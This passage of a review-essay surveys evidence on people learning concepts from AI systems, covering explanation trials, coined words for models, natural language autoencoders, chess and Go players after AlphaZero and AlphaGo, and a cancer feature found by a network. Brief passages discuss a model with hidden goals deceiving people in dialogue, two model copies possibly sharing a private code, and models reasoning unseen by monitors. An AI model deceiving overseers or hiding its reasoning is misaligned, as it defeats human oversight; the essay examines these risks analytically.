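Ai and colleagues then looked at the 56 people who had done better on their first question. On circuits, those given expert explanations scored about one standard deviation higher than those who taught themselves (p = 0.046), and also scored higher than those given machine-written explanations. Machine-written explanations again showed no advantage over self-study (p = 0.75). These analyses were exploratory, and the researchers also divided people by reading time and analyzed difficult questions separately. With so many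 comparisons in such small groups, some of the apparent benefits may be due to chance.

The expert explanations were short and focused on the main decision rule, while the machine-written ones were longer and more carefully structured. That fits the cognitive window, though the trial did not vary length separately from their other differences.

The language models in the trial are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 wrote the final explanations in early 2025 or later, and the coding models were older and much smaller. Current models might do better, but even a stronger model could have the same problem if researchers select its explanations using judges that reward depth and detail, as the trial did. Researchers should instead select explanations by how much people learn from them.

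### New words for machine concepts

The idea of a pair made a winning strategy short enough to learn. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people need new words, or neologisms, for many more such ideas in order to understand AI. Chess players can discuss a position quickly because words like "fork" and "pin" save them from describing the arrangement of pieces every time.

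A new word can also keep people from assuming they already understand a machine's concept. OpenAI researchers found a single number inside a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new name, to remind people that the machine's version of sentiment probably differs from theirs.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing words may be enough to explain any new idea at length, but they argue for new words because long descriptions are hard to combine. Someone who has the word "house" can easily form "houseboat" and "courthouse". This argument is convincing, and the cognitive window gives another reason to want short names, but a name doesn't teach anyone what it refers to, as Hewitt and colleagues point out. They think a successful new word has to refer to something just beyond what people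 already understand.

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to add words to a language model. A language model turns each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added one new embedding to Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, and left all its other weights unchanged. They gave the model questions that ended with a request for a certain kind of answer, which the new word named. They then adjusted the new embedding until the model's answers resembled examples of that kind, such as one-sentence answers.

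They could then ask the model what the new word meant. To check its answer, they replaced the new word in the prompt with the model's own description or synonym and measured whether the model's responses still changed in the same way. In the table, 0% means the responses were no different from the model's usual ones, 100% means they matched the training examples, and values above 100% mean they went further than the examples.

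| Kind of answer | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Long | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Average of all seven kinds | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions did well on average, but Gemma wrote them with help from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which summarised Gemma's answers to 12 questions about each word. The description of the word that made Gemma overuse "like" failed badly.

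Some synonyms worked on the model but made no sense to people. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. When they asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for one-sentence answers, it suggested "lack", among other words. They then asked it for "a lack answer" to various questions, and the average answer length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe this way, most of the reply was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

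The check measures only whether a description changes a model's behaviour. "Lack" does change it, but a person who reads "lack" learns nothing about short answers. A description could therefore pass the check and be useless for teaching, so researchers would still need to test whether people who read it can recognise new examples.

Most of the concepts in this experiment were also ones the researchers already had, such as brevity and flattery. The closest to a machine's own concept was "answers that Gemini considers more probable", which has no simple description in human terms. When asked for such an answer, Gemma gave one 67% of the time with a new word but only 28% of the time with five examples in its prompt. The experiment did not test whether people could learn what those answers have in common.

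A new word could still help a person learn. Someone who doesn't understand it can ask the model to apply it to any question, then to answer again without it, and compare the two answers. This gives them more examples and contrasts than any fixed lesson could. They would need this practice, because a new word alone isn't enough even for machines. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study in which replacing one word with a newly coined near-synonym cut machine translation performance nearly in half on average.

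### Teaching by dialogue

A fixed lesson can't respond to a learner's mistakes. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should use conversation to teach people what the models have learned. The model would keep track of what the learner understands, offer help without waiting for a question, and change its approach when the learner is confused. It would aim for tasks that the learner can't yet do alone but can do with guidance.

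Their main example is an imagined version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new idea under an invented name like "super_chess_37", set puzzles to suit that player, and answer questions.

To test whether a player has learned the concept, Kim and colleagues suggest showing the player new positions and asking whether the machine would classify them as containing it. This works when researchers can get the machine's classification of any position. The test also needs a sensible mix of positions, because if only one in ten contains the concept, a player who always answers "no" will be right 90% of the time. A player who recognises the concept may still be unable to use it. When the machine's classification isn't available, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring the result that matters,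 such as whether the player's chess rating rises.

A machine that can talk might still be unable to explain its own skill. Kim and colleagues compare this to native speakers, who produce grammatical sentences easily but struggle to teach the rules. They hope the learner's questions could help both sides work out what the machine is doing. A similar approach worked for chick sexing, but the psychologists also tested their account on beginners. If the conversation ends without such a test, the learner could be left with a plausible but false explanation.

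Deliberate deception is another risk. Kim and colleagues say that dialogue depends on a cooperative model, so it may be the wrong tool for finding out whether a model has hidden goals. Researchers could check the model's internal activity during the conversation for contradictions with what it says, but they would need a reliable way to read that activity.

Dialogue also makes it hard to compare learners or repeat an experiment, because two learners will ask different questions and so receive different lessons. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people in early tests, but the model judges in the circuit trial were poor predictors of what would help people. A stand-in that studies the lesson and takes a test might do better than a judge, but researchers would have to check its scores against those of real learners.

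A conversation also leaves little for others to examine. A good tutorial may help only the person who had it, unlike a rule, which can go into a textbook. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a report at the end, which people could check and share. That report may matter as much as the conversation in getting a field to adopt a machine's concept.

### Translating internal activity into text

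Other researchers have tried to turn a model's internal activity directly into language. *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's representations. Such training requires examples that researchers can already answer suitably, so it is poorly suited to finding something nobody knows.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need correct answers. It uses two copies of the language model being studied. The first receives a representation, h, from a layer of the original model and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second receives only those paragraphs and produces a reconstruction, ĥ. Training rewards the pair for a small squared error, ‖h − ĥ‖². Anthropic, which developed the method, counts an explanation as good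 if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

The researchers measured success by

share of variation explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean representation).

Always guessing the mean representation would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Preliminary training of both copies on summaries of ordinary text brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and the finished versions reached 0.6–0.8.

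The two copies could have developed a private code in which words like "lack" had meanings only they understood. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so the second copy seems to rely mostly on the explanations' ordinary meaning.

They also checked whether the explanations described something that affected the model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model wrote the next one, the explanation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the explanation, along with related words, and used the second copy to turn both versions back into numbers. They then shifted the model's representation in the direction of the difference between the two sets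 of numbers. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, usually to "mouse" or "house".

Many details in the explanations were false. For a text about a historical dynasty, an explanation might name a king the text never mentioned. General themes were more often right than specific details, and claims that recurred in the explanations for several nearby words were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for recurring themes and use other methods to check anything important. In one case, the explanations suggested that an early version of Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian because it took the users for Russian speakers. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers into English.

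That is a useful discovery about a model, but teaching people a concept that only a machine has would be harder. Each explanation describes the model's activity at one point in one text, so someone would have to compare many explanations to find a reusable idea. Like the labels of sparse autoencoder features, the explanations are limited to existing words, so the 20–40% of variation they don't capture might include part of a concept that has no name.

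The method also depends on the original model being able to write. A copy of AlphaZero can't write, so researchers would have to train a separate language model to interpret its numbers. They would also need something to replace the text summaries that the two copies of Claude were first trained on.

A simpler approach is to read out individual words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a tool that does this and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning than earlier versions. It also filters out words that seem spurious, which makes the results easier to read. But anyone looking for machine-only concepts should examine the words it removes, because "lack" would have looked spurious too.

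These tools are becoming more important because models write down less of their reasoning. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Someone learning from its written reasoning may therefore miss the part they most need. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. He says translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. According to him, Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

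A teacher could use a less reliable tool than a safety monitor needs, provided that someone checks its suggestions before learners rely on them. If an explanation says that a text mentions a king, a reader can easily check the text. To check an explanation of a chess plan, someone has to find new positions where the stated reason predicts a different move than other obvious reasons would, and see which move the program plays.

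## What have chess and Go players learned from machines?

The first people to study a machine's perfect play used tablebases. A tablebase is a table of best play for every position in a chess endgame, and a computer builds one by working backwards. It marks every position in which White has already won, then every position from which White can move to one of those, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a marked one, and so on. The finished table gives the result of every position and the number of moves a win takes, but does not explain them.

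### Two bishops against a knight

In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Laboratories, computed the table for king and two bishops against king and knight. Since the 1850s players had thought that Black could often draw by keeping the knight near a corner with the king beside it. Thompson's table showed that White can force Black out of this position and usually win, although the win can take up to 66 moves.

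John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist, then tried to master the ending from Thompson's table. He studied its best lines, looked for the ideas behind them, and played against the computer, which defended perfectly. He came to understand parts of the winning method, but after long study he still couldn't win reliably.

Roycroft could not have memorised the answers, because the five pieces can stand in about 230 million ways (32 × 32 × 62 × 61 × 60, since each bishop stays on the 32 squares of one colour), before removing illegal positions and mirror images. He needed a few ideas that would cover them, and the table contains none. It can show that a move has lengthened the win from 40 moves to 45, but not why. White may also play many moves in a row without capturing anything or visibly trapping Black's king, so a learner can't easily tell what those moves are for. Roycroft had quicker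 and more reliable feedback than the physicists who learned Feynman's diagrams, but his experience suggests that even perfect feedback on every move isn't enough for someone who can't see the intermediate goals.

At the Linares tournament in 1992, grandmasters Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game (stopped it to finish later) in a position that could lead to the same ending, two bishops against a knight. According to *A Database as a Second*, Timman prepared with published computer analysis of the ending and won. The article adds that endgame databases had little other effect on grandmaster play.

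Timman's task was easier than Roycroft's because he knew roughly which positions to expect and his opponent was a person who could make mistakes. His win shows that a strong player can use a machine's analysis in a real game without the machine present. One game can't show whether he had learned a general method or some well-chosen lines.

Researchers later tried to extract the missing ideas from a tablebase. In 2009 Matej Guid, Ivan Bratko and colleagues in Slovenia worked on checkmate with a bishop and a knight, an ending that takes up to 33 moves and that many club players never learn. A chess expert explained why moves made sense in particular positions. A learning program turned the explanations into general rules, checked them against the tablebase, and returned cases where they failed so the expert could improve them. This produced an ordered list of goals, such as confining the king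 and driving it towards the right corner, that a player can pursue while looking only a little way ahead. Chess teachers who reviewed the method considered it suitable for teaching.

This gives learners the intermediate goals that Roycroft lacked. But the expert supplied the ideas, and players already knew how to win this ending. The tablebase mainly showed where the human explanations were wrong or incomplete.

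### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and tested whether strong players could learn from examples of them. In an earlier version of the study, from 2023, they thank the four participants by name. They were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All are grandmasters, and three had ratings between 2700 and 2800, a level that only a few dozen players reach.

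The experiment had three phases. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's moves and some of the continuations it had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers split the puzzles between the first and last phases at random and never told the players which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

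The study gives a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the puzzles in the second phase again. Each player saw only 24 to 31 different positions:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

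The 2023 version gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which is 7 out of 16. The 2025 version gives 7 out of 15 but still reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits a score out of 16. In both versions, this player solved one more puzzle than before.

All four improved, and together they solved 11 more puzzles. The player who had started at zero solved five of those. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts that the researchers tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

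Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, which would make the gain very hard to attribute to chance. But their other figures imply a larger standard error. If the changes in score varied as little as those figures allow, there would be five gains of two puzzles, three gains of one, three unchanged scores and two losses of one. The standard deviation would then be 1.14, and the standard error would be 1.14/√13, or 0.32. Even in this best case, the 95% interval for the average gain runs from about 0.2 to 1.5 puzzles. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

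### A concept learned and a concept missed

One grandmaster's score rose from zero to two out of four on puzzles about a concept that involves improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then goes back to e3, but the pawn move has weakened the protection around Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which is good for White with the pawn on h6 but would lose if Black had not moved it there.

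In another puzzle, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that stopped a Black knight from advancing and prepared to push the pawn in front of White's king. Players normally avoid that push because it exposes the king. The grandmaster had missed both ideas but appreciated them afterwards, calling the bishop move "clever" and the pawn push "not natural".

In the final phase, the same grandmaster found a bishop move that forced a Black rook into a passive position before White began to play on the other side of the board. The grandmaster also found a move for Black that improved a bishop and discouraged White from advancing a pawn. These moves resemble the earlier ones, but fairly loosely. Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear exactly what the examples have in common.

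Two correct answers are also weak evidence. A player with a 25% chance of solving each puzzle, the average before teaching, would get at least two out of four right about 26% of the time without learning anything. With 13 concepts, we should expect a few such results.

The other concept that the 2023 version describes in detail is to gain space and active pieces instead of winning back material. Before the teaching, a grandmaster solved a puzzle based on this concept by pushing a pawn in front of White's king. AlphaZero's continuation showed that White was in no hurry, despite being a pawn down, and included a queen move that the grandmaster hadn't considered. In a position from the final phase, AlphaZero pushed a pawn on the edge of the board instead of winning back material. The same grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could defend the extra pawn with a rook.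 In AlphaZero's evaluation, the rook would be badly placed there, and AlphaZero kept pushing its own pawn to break up Black's pawns.

This player seems to have understood AlphaZero's plan after seeing it, but went back to counting material in the new position. Schut and colleagues suggest that learning the concept may take more examples.

### What the puzzle scores measure

The score can overstate or understate what a player understood. The grandmaster who pushed the pawn in front of White's king got a point despite missing an important part of the plan. After the teaching, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but then chose another and scored nothing. Schut and colleagues call this overthinking and suspect that players fell back on familiar strategies. Or the players may have learned to recognise the kind of move AlphaZero tends to play without being able to judge when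 it works.

Matching AlphaZero's moves is also a stricter test than playing well, since a position may have more than one good move. Schut and colleagues point out that people often choose a safer or simpler move that is slightly worse against perfect play. The experiment would count such a choice as a failure to learn, even if the player had good practical reasons for it.

The comparison between phases is weak because each phase used different puzzles. Random assignment prevents a systematic bias, but with only four puzzles per concept in each phase, one set could easily be harder than the other. Giving half the players the sets in the opposite order would have helped. There was also no self-taught group, so some of the gain may have come from practice, or from AlphaZero's solutions prompting players to look for more complicated moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility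 but think it less likely with top grandmasters, who look for such moves routinely. That is reasonable, but the players started with only 25% correct, so they had room to benefit from such a hint.

Nobody tested the players again weeks later or looked for the concepts in their tournament games. At least one participant, Kramnik, already knew AlphaZero's style because he had helped to study its chess. The experiment shows that top players can improve at finding AlphaZero's moves after seeing only four examples per concept, but it doesn't establish that they learned the concepts the researchers had in mind.

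### Have chess engines made top players better?

If AlphaZero's ideas help, they might also show up in the games of players who studied it on their own. DeepMind never released AlphaZero to the public, but it published some of the program's games, starting in December 2017. Leela Chess Zero, a free program based on the same method, appeared in 2018.

In *Computers and chess masters*, Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024) looked for an effect of computers on play in more than 11.6 million moves from 1985 to 2021. They compared the moves of each year's top 20 players, top 20 under the age of 20 and top 20 over 65 with those of the engine Stockfish. They left out the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level often know by heart.

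The quality of the top players' moves improved gradually over the period, with no jump after the new programs arrived, and fell in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that faster time limits and playing from home during the pandemic may have contributed to the fall. In the 1990s, only the juniors had a clear jump, around 1999, when strong chess programs and online game collections were becoming widely available.

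In 2019 Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, called AlphaZero his hero and said, "I have become a very different player in terms of style". He began to sacrifice material more often for active pieces and long-term advantages. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss, winning 42 of them. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among his best, but slightly less accurate than at his peak in 2012 and 2013.

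Accuracy may be the wrong measure here. A player who learns to value activity over material will reach different positions and may create harder problems for opponents, but an engine won't score the new moves much higher if the old ones were nearly as good. Carlsen's change of style resembles the concept that the grandmaster in the experiment failed to learn. His own account is evidence that he adopted some of AlphaZero's ideas, but the measurements can't confirm it.

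Chess players also had less to gain, because the best older engines were already rated about 200 points above the best players, who had trained with them for years before the new programs arrived. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the new generation added fewer than 30 points. They also describe an earlier comparison in which West German players, who could buy chess computers in the 1980s, improved more than Soviet players, who couldn't. Only players weaker than the computers benefited. Someone who already trains with a machine that always beats them may not notice when it gets slightly stronger.

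### Go after AlphaGo

Go players had much more to gain than chess players. Before AlphaGo, the best Go programs were far weaker than the top professionals. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest, was rated about 2,000 on a scale where the best people came close to 4,000. AlphaGo's successors passed 5,000. Within about two years, professionals went from having no useful program to learn from to having one far stronger than they were.

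Researchers measure the effect by using a strong Go program to evaluate each move. If the program's choice would give a player a 52% chance of winning and the player's actual move gives 48.5%, the player has lost 3.5 percentage points. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) applied this method to 1.3 million moves by 357 Korean professionals and found a typical loss of about 3.5 points per move.

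In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) extended the method to 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They considered only the first 60 moves of each game, because earlier research had found that most of the learning from AI happened there. Move quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of strong programs in 2017.

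Players also began to leave known paths earlier. In each game, Shin and colleagues found the first move that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in their collection, and called it the novel move. It tends to come later every year, because the collection keeps growing, but after AlphaGo it suddenly came earlier. To see whether these moves were any good, they estimated

quality = b₁ × After + b₂ × Novel + b₃ × After × Novel + effects of the player and the move number.

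After is 1 for moves played after the new programs arrived and 0 for earlier ones, and Novel is 1 for a game's novel move and 0 for its other moves. The estimates were b₁ = 0.60, b₂ = −0.61 and b₃ = 0.52. Adding them up gives the average quality of each kind of move, compared with ordinary moves before AlphaGo:

| | Before AlphaGo | After |
|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

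Before AlphaGo, professional Go players' novel moves were usually worse than the known ones, but afterwards they were almost as good. The players may have become better at inventing moves, or they may have played novel moves that they had already checked with a program at home.

A rise that coincides with AlphaGo could have another cause, such as better training for young players. Two further studies, which Bilalić and colleagues summarise, make the software a more likely explanation. Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed about the same until a free program became available in early 2017. It then improved by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years. The year between AlphaGo's victory and the improvement suggests that watching AlphaGo's games helped little, and that players needed a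 program they could use to analyse their own positions.

Younger players gained much more than older ones, perhaps because they had fewer habits to unlearn or spent more time with the software. In the second study, Shin and other colleagues looked at Korean players who were in the army when the program came out and had no access to it. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers are the closest thing in Go to an untaught control group, though the comparison is imperfect because they may also have had less time to practise.

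### Memorised moves or learned ideas?

Go players could be making better and more novel moves by memorising the program's answers, without learning concepts. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways.

The researchers first removed every move that matched the program's top choice, about 40% of them. The quality of the remaining 60% had also risen, so players weren't improving only by repeating the program's top choice. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so players could rarely have memorised the whole game up to that point. The quality of moves 21 to 50 had still improved. Players also replied better when an opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line. Novel moves came earlier in the game, even when they differed from the program's choice.

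These results rule out the simplest kind of memorisation, in which players recite one best line from the beginning, but players could still have memorised smaller pieces. Go players learn standard sequences for a single corner, called joseki, which they can use in many games, so a game may be new as a whole even though one corner follows a sequence both players have studied. A player can also use the program to find how to punish a common mistake and memorise the answer, which would improve replies to opponents who depart from the best line. The program that scored the moves also wasn't necessarily the one that players had studied, so a move that differed from its first choice could still have been memorised from another program.

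A better test would use positions where the memorised local move is wrong because of stones elsewhere on the board. Only a player who understands the sequence, rather than just remembering it, will choose a different move. Researchers could find such positions by moving or removing a distant stone in existing games and checking whether the program's preferred move changes. They could then compare players before and after 2017, or players with and without access to the software.

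On present evidence, professional Go players have learned more from machines than a list of opening moves. They have probably learned many local patterns and some general judgement about when to use them, but nobody has measured how much each has improved their play.

### How much did openings change?

Evidence over a longer period shows a less dramatic change than the revolution Go players describe. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024. He focused on Black's first move and White's reply because these largely determine a game's family of openings.

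After allowing for the symmetry of the board, players had used only 256 combinations, and the eight most popular covered 90% of games. Beheim measures variety by the effective number of openings:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of games that use opening i. If players use two openings equally often, D is 2. If they use one in 90% of games and the other in 10%, D is about 1.4, because the second adds little variety. Over the whole collection, D is about 11.

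Go openings became moderately more varied when the new programs arrived. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but within a few years the pace of change had returned to its level before AlphaGo. Moves 3 to 5 followed the same pattern. When Beheim compared the first 50 moves of games from different periods, he found that existing groups of openings had expanded somewhat but no new group had appeared. Professionals in the 1930s, who had no computers, had changed the opening much more.

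This is consistent with the finding that novel moves became more common, because a player can begin with a familiar pair of moves and follow them with something new. Beheim notes that learners now often hear that the usual reply to a certain move is good, but that a reply first suggested by AI is better. A player can use this correction to known theory without learning a new general idea.

The programs also confirmed much of what people already knew. The later ones learned without human games and still arrived at the main families of openings that players had developed over the twentieth century. Players therefore had less to learn about openings than AlphaGo's strength might suggest.

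Openings can also spread for reasons unrelated to understanding. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the 20th century, criticised an eighth move for White. The move had been growing more popular and had a respectable record, but professionals soon stopped playing it. Beheim sees this as an example of people following a prestigious source. A superhuman program has even more prestige, so players may adopt its moves for the same reason.

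### Keeping more of the board unsettled

A broader change in style would be harder to explain as players memorising moves. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a change in professional games from 1980 to 2026. It measured "tension", or how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on each other.

Their method treats each connected group of stones and each disputed area as a point in a network. They used KataGo to estimate who would end up owning each part of the board, then placed an extra stone at random and recorded how the estimates changed. If two nearby parts tended to change together, the method gave them a strong link. The weight of a link is

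w = e^(−d/L) × |average of Δ₁Δ₂| × √(E₁E₂) / 19.

Here d is the distance between the two parts, and L is a length that shrinks as the board fills up. Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the changes in their expected ownership, and E₁ and E₂ adjust for things like the size of an area and how close a group is to capture. 19 is the width of the board.

Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these weights, and it grows when many parts are linked at once. If every link has a strength of 1, two linked parts have a tension of 1, three parts in a chain have a tension of about 1.4, and three parts all linked to each other have a tension of 2. In the last case, settling any one fight affects the other two.

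Professionals after 2016 kept tension consistently higher than those between 2000 and 2015, and closer to the level of Leela Zero, a program built on AlphaGo's methods. They hadn't simply copied where programs tend to put stones. Compared with earlier professionals, they played slightly closer to the previous move and more often in contact with the opponent's stones, whereas a mixed group of tournament programs played farther from the previous move and less often in contact.

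This looks more like a general idea than any other finding about Go players. The players seem more willing to leave several areas unresolved and play elsewhere, even long after the opening. But tension isn't a measure of skill, since random moves produce more of it than professional play for most of the game, and among amateurs it falls as players get stronger. The openings players now learn from programs might also lead to more complicated positions later, even if the players have no new idea about tension.

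The timing is a further difficulty. Tension was fairly stable until 2007. It began to rise after 2008, eight years before AlphaGo, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise to programs such as Crazy Stone, but those programs were much weaker than professionals and so are unlikely to have taught them strategy. Something else probably started the trend. AlphaGo and its successors may have strengthened it, but the study had no comparison group of players without access to the software.

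Professionals also haven't fully learned to handle these positions. In games that are still close, their error rate rises steadily through the late middlegame as unresolved fights accumulate, while the tournament programs' error rate seems to stay low.

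## Have scientists and doctors taken up concepts found by AI models?

Doctors want evidence from patients before they use a sign of disease that a model has found, and gathering it can take years. Researchers first have to work out what the model relied on and put it into words, then check that other people can recognise it and that it predicts something in new data. A sign of dangerous colon cancer has gone through more of these steps than any other medical example.

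### Fat next to tumour cells

After a surgeon removes a colon cancer, a pathologist examines thin, stained slices of it under a microscope. In stage II the cancer has not reached the lymph nodes, and in stage III it has. Chemotherapy after surgery helps a small share of stage II patients and can have serious side effects, but doctors find it hard to tell which patients it will help.

Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from the slides of 3,652 patients at a hospital in Graz, Austria. Nobody told it what to look for. During training it received 16 small patches of a patient's tumour at a time and gave the patient a risk score, f. For each patient who died of the cancer, training increased the fraction

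e^f for the patient who died / sum of e^f for all patients still being followed at that time.

If three patients with scores of 1, 0 and 0 are still being followed, and the patient with a score of 1 dies, the fraction is e/(e + 2), or about 0.58. Raising that patient's score relative to the others would bring the fraction closer to 1.

The network predicted five-year survival with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 on two sets of new patients from the same hospital. Pathologists' standard measures, together with age and sex, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores, so it was also using other information.

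To find out what, Wulczyn and colleagues used a second network, which judges how similar two images look, to sort the tumour patches into 200 groups. The amounts of each group in a patient's slides explained 73% of the variation in risk scores in one set of patients and 80% in the other. Ten groups alone explained about 60%. Three pathologists then looked at samples from those ten groups and described what they saw. One group consisted mostly of out-of-focus patches.

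The group of patches with the highest risk scores showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells beside fat (adipose tissue). Wulczyn and colleagues named this pattern the tumour adipose feature. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next group. Among the warning signs that pathologists already knew, tumour cells that had entered blood or lymph vessels had the highest average score, 1.03. The amount of the new feature predicted five-year survival almost as well as the whole network did, with an AUC of 0.66 compared with the network's 0.68.

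The feature predicted survival even among tumours that pathologists had placed in the same depth category. This suggests that it measures more than depth, although a tumour that grows through the muscle of the bowel wall does run into fat on the other side. It is less certain that the survival network itself represents "tumour beside fat" as a single concept. The groups came from the second network, and the study shows only that the survival network tends to give patches in this group high scores.

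People easily learned to spot the feature. Three researchers without training in tissue pathology and two pathologists each judged 200 patches. The researchers matched the machine's grouping 90–95.5% of the time, and the pathologists 87% and 90.5%. Five people are too few to conclude that medical training makes no difference, but people evidently don't need it to recognize the feature once they have seen some examples.

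### Pathologists score the feature themselves

A pathologist has to judge a whole tumour rather than a patch cut out by a computer. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues tested whether the feature still predicted survival when people did all the scoring. Two pathologists in Monza, Italy, studied and discussed the example patches from Graz and practised on some of their hospital's old cases. They then used ordinary microscopes to examine slides from 258 other patients, without knowing who had survived. For each patient, they recorded whether the feature was absent, present in one place, present in several places or widespread.

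The two pathologists gave the same one of the four scores in 72% of cases, and they agreed in 90% of cases on whether the feature was widespread. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people each label a fifth of the cases "widespread" at random, they will agree 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of the time. Kappa measures how much of the remaining 32% they gain by agreeing more often than chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives 0.22/0.32, or about 0.69. L'Imperio and colleagues report the same value. Pathologists agree less than this on some signs they have used for decades, such as tumour cells in vessels, for which reported kappas are only 0.23–0.28 on standard slides.

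Survival differed most for patients with the widespread feature. Six years into follow-up, 40 of the 63 patients in that group had died, compared with 71 of the other 195. The table gives hazard ratios adjusted for stage. A hazard ratio of 1.87 means patients in that group died at 1.87 times the rate of patients without the feature.

| Amount of the feature | Patients | Hazard ratio for death from any cause (95% interval) |
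|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 |
| One place | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) |
| Several places | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) |

The result for the widespread feature held after further adjustment for age, sex and other signs in the tumour (hazard ratio 1.79). For death from the cancer itself, the hazard ratio was 2.29, but the confidence interval was wide (1.09 to 4.70) because there were only 36 such deaths.

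The effect was smaller than the researchers had expected. They planned the study to detect a hazard ratio of 2.5, but their main comparison, which grouped "several places" with "widespread", gave 1.55. The table suggests that a different cutoff would have worked better, but researchers would have to confirm this on new patients. The study also tested only two pathologists, both at one hospital, so it can't show that others would learn the feature equally well. Google, which had developed the original model, partly funded the study and helped design it, though its employees did not have access to the complete data.

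Even so, this is good evidence that people can learn a concept from an AI system. The pathologists learned a feature from a machine's examples, then used it on new patients in another country without the machine, and their scores provided information that the cancer's stage did not. The study didn't test whether they became better at predicting a patient's survival overall. That would have required asking them for predictions before and after they learned the feature.

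### The version that pathologists found on their own

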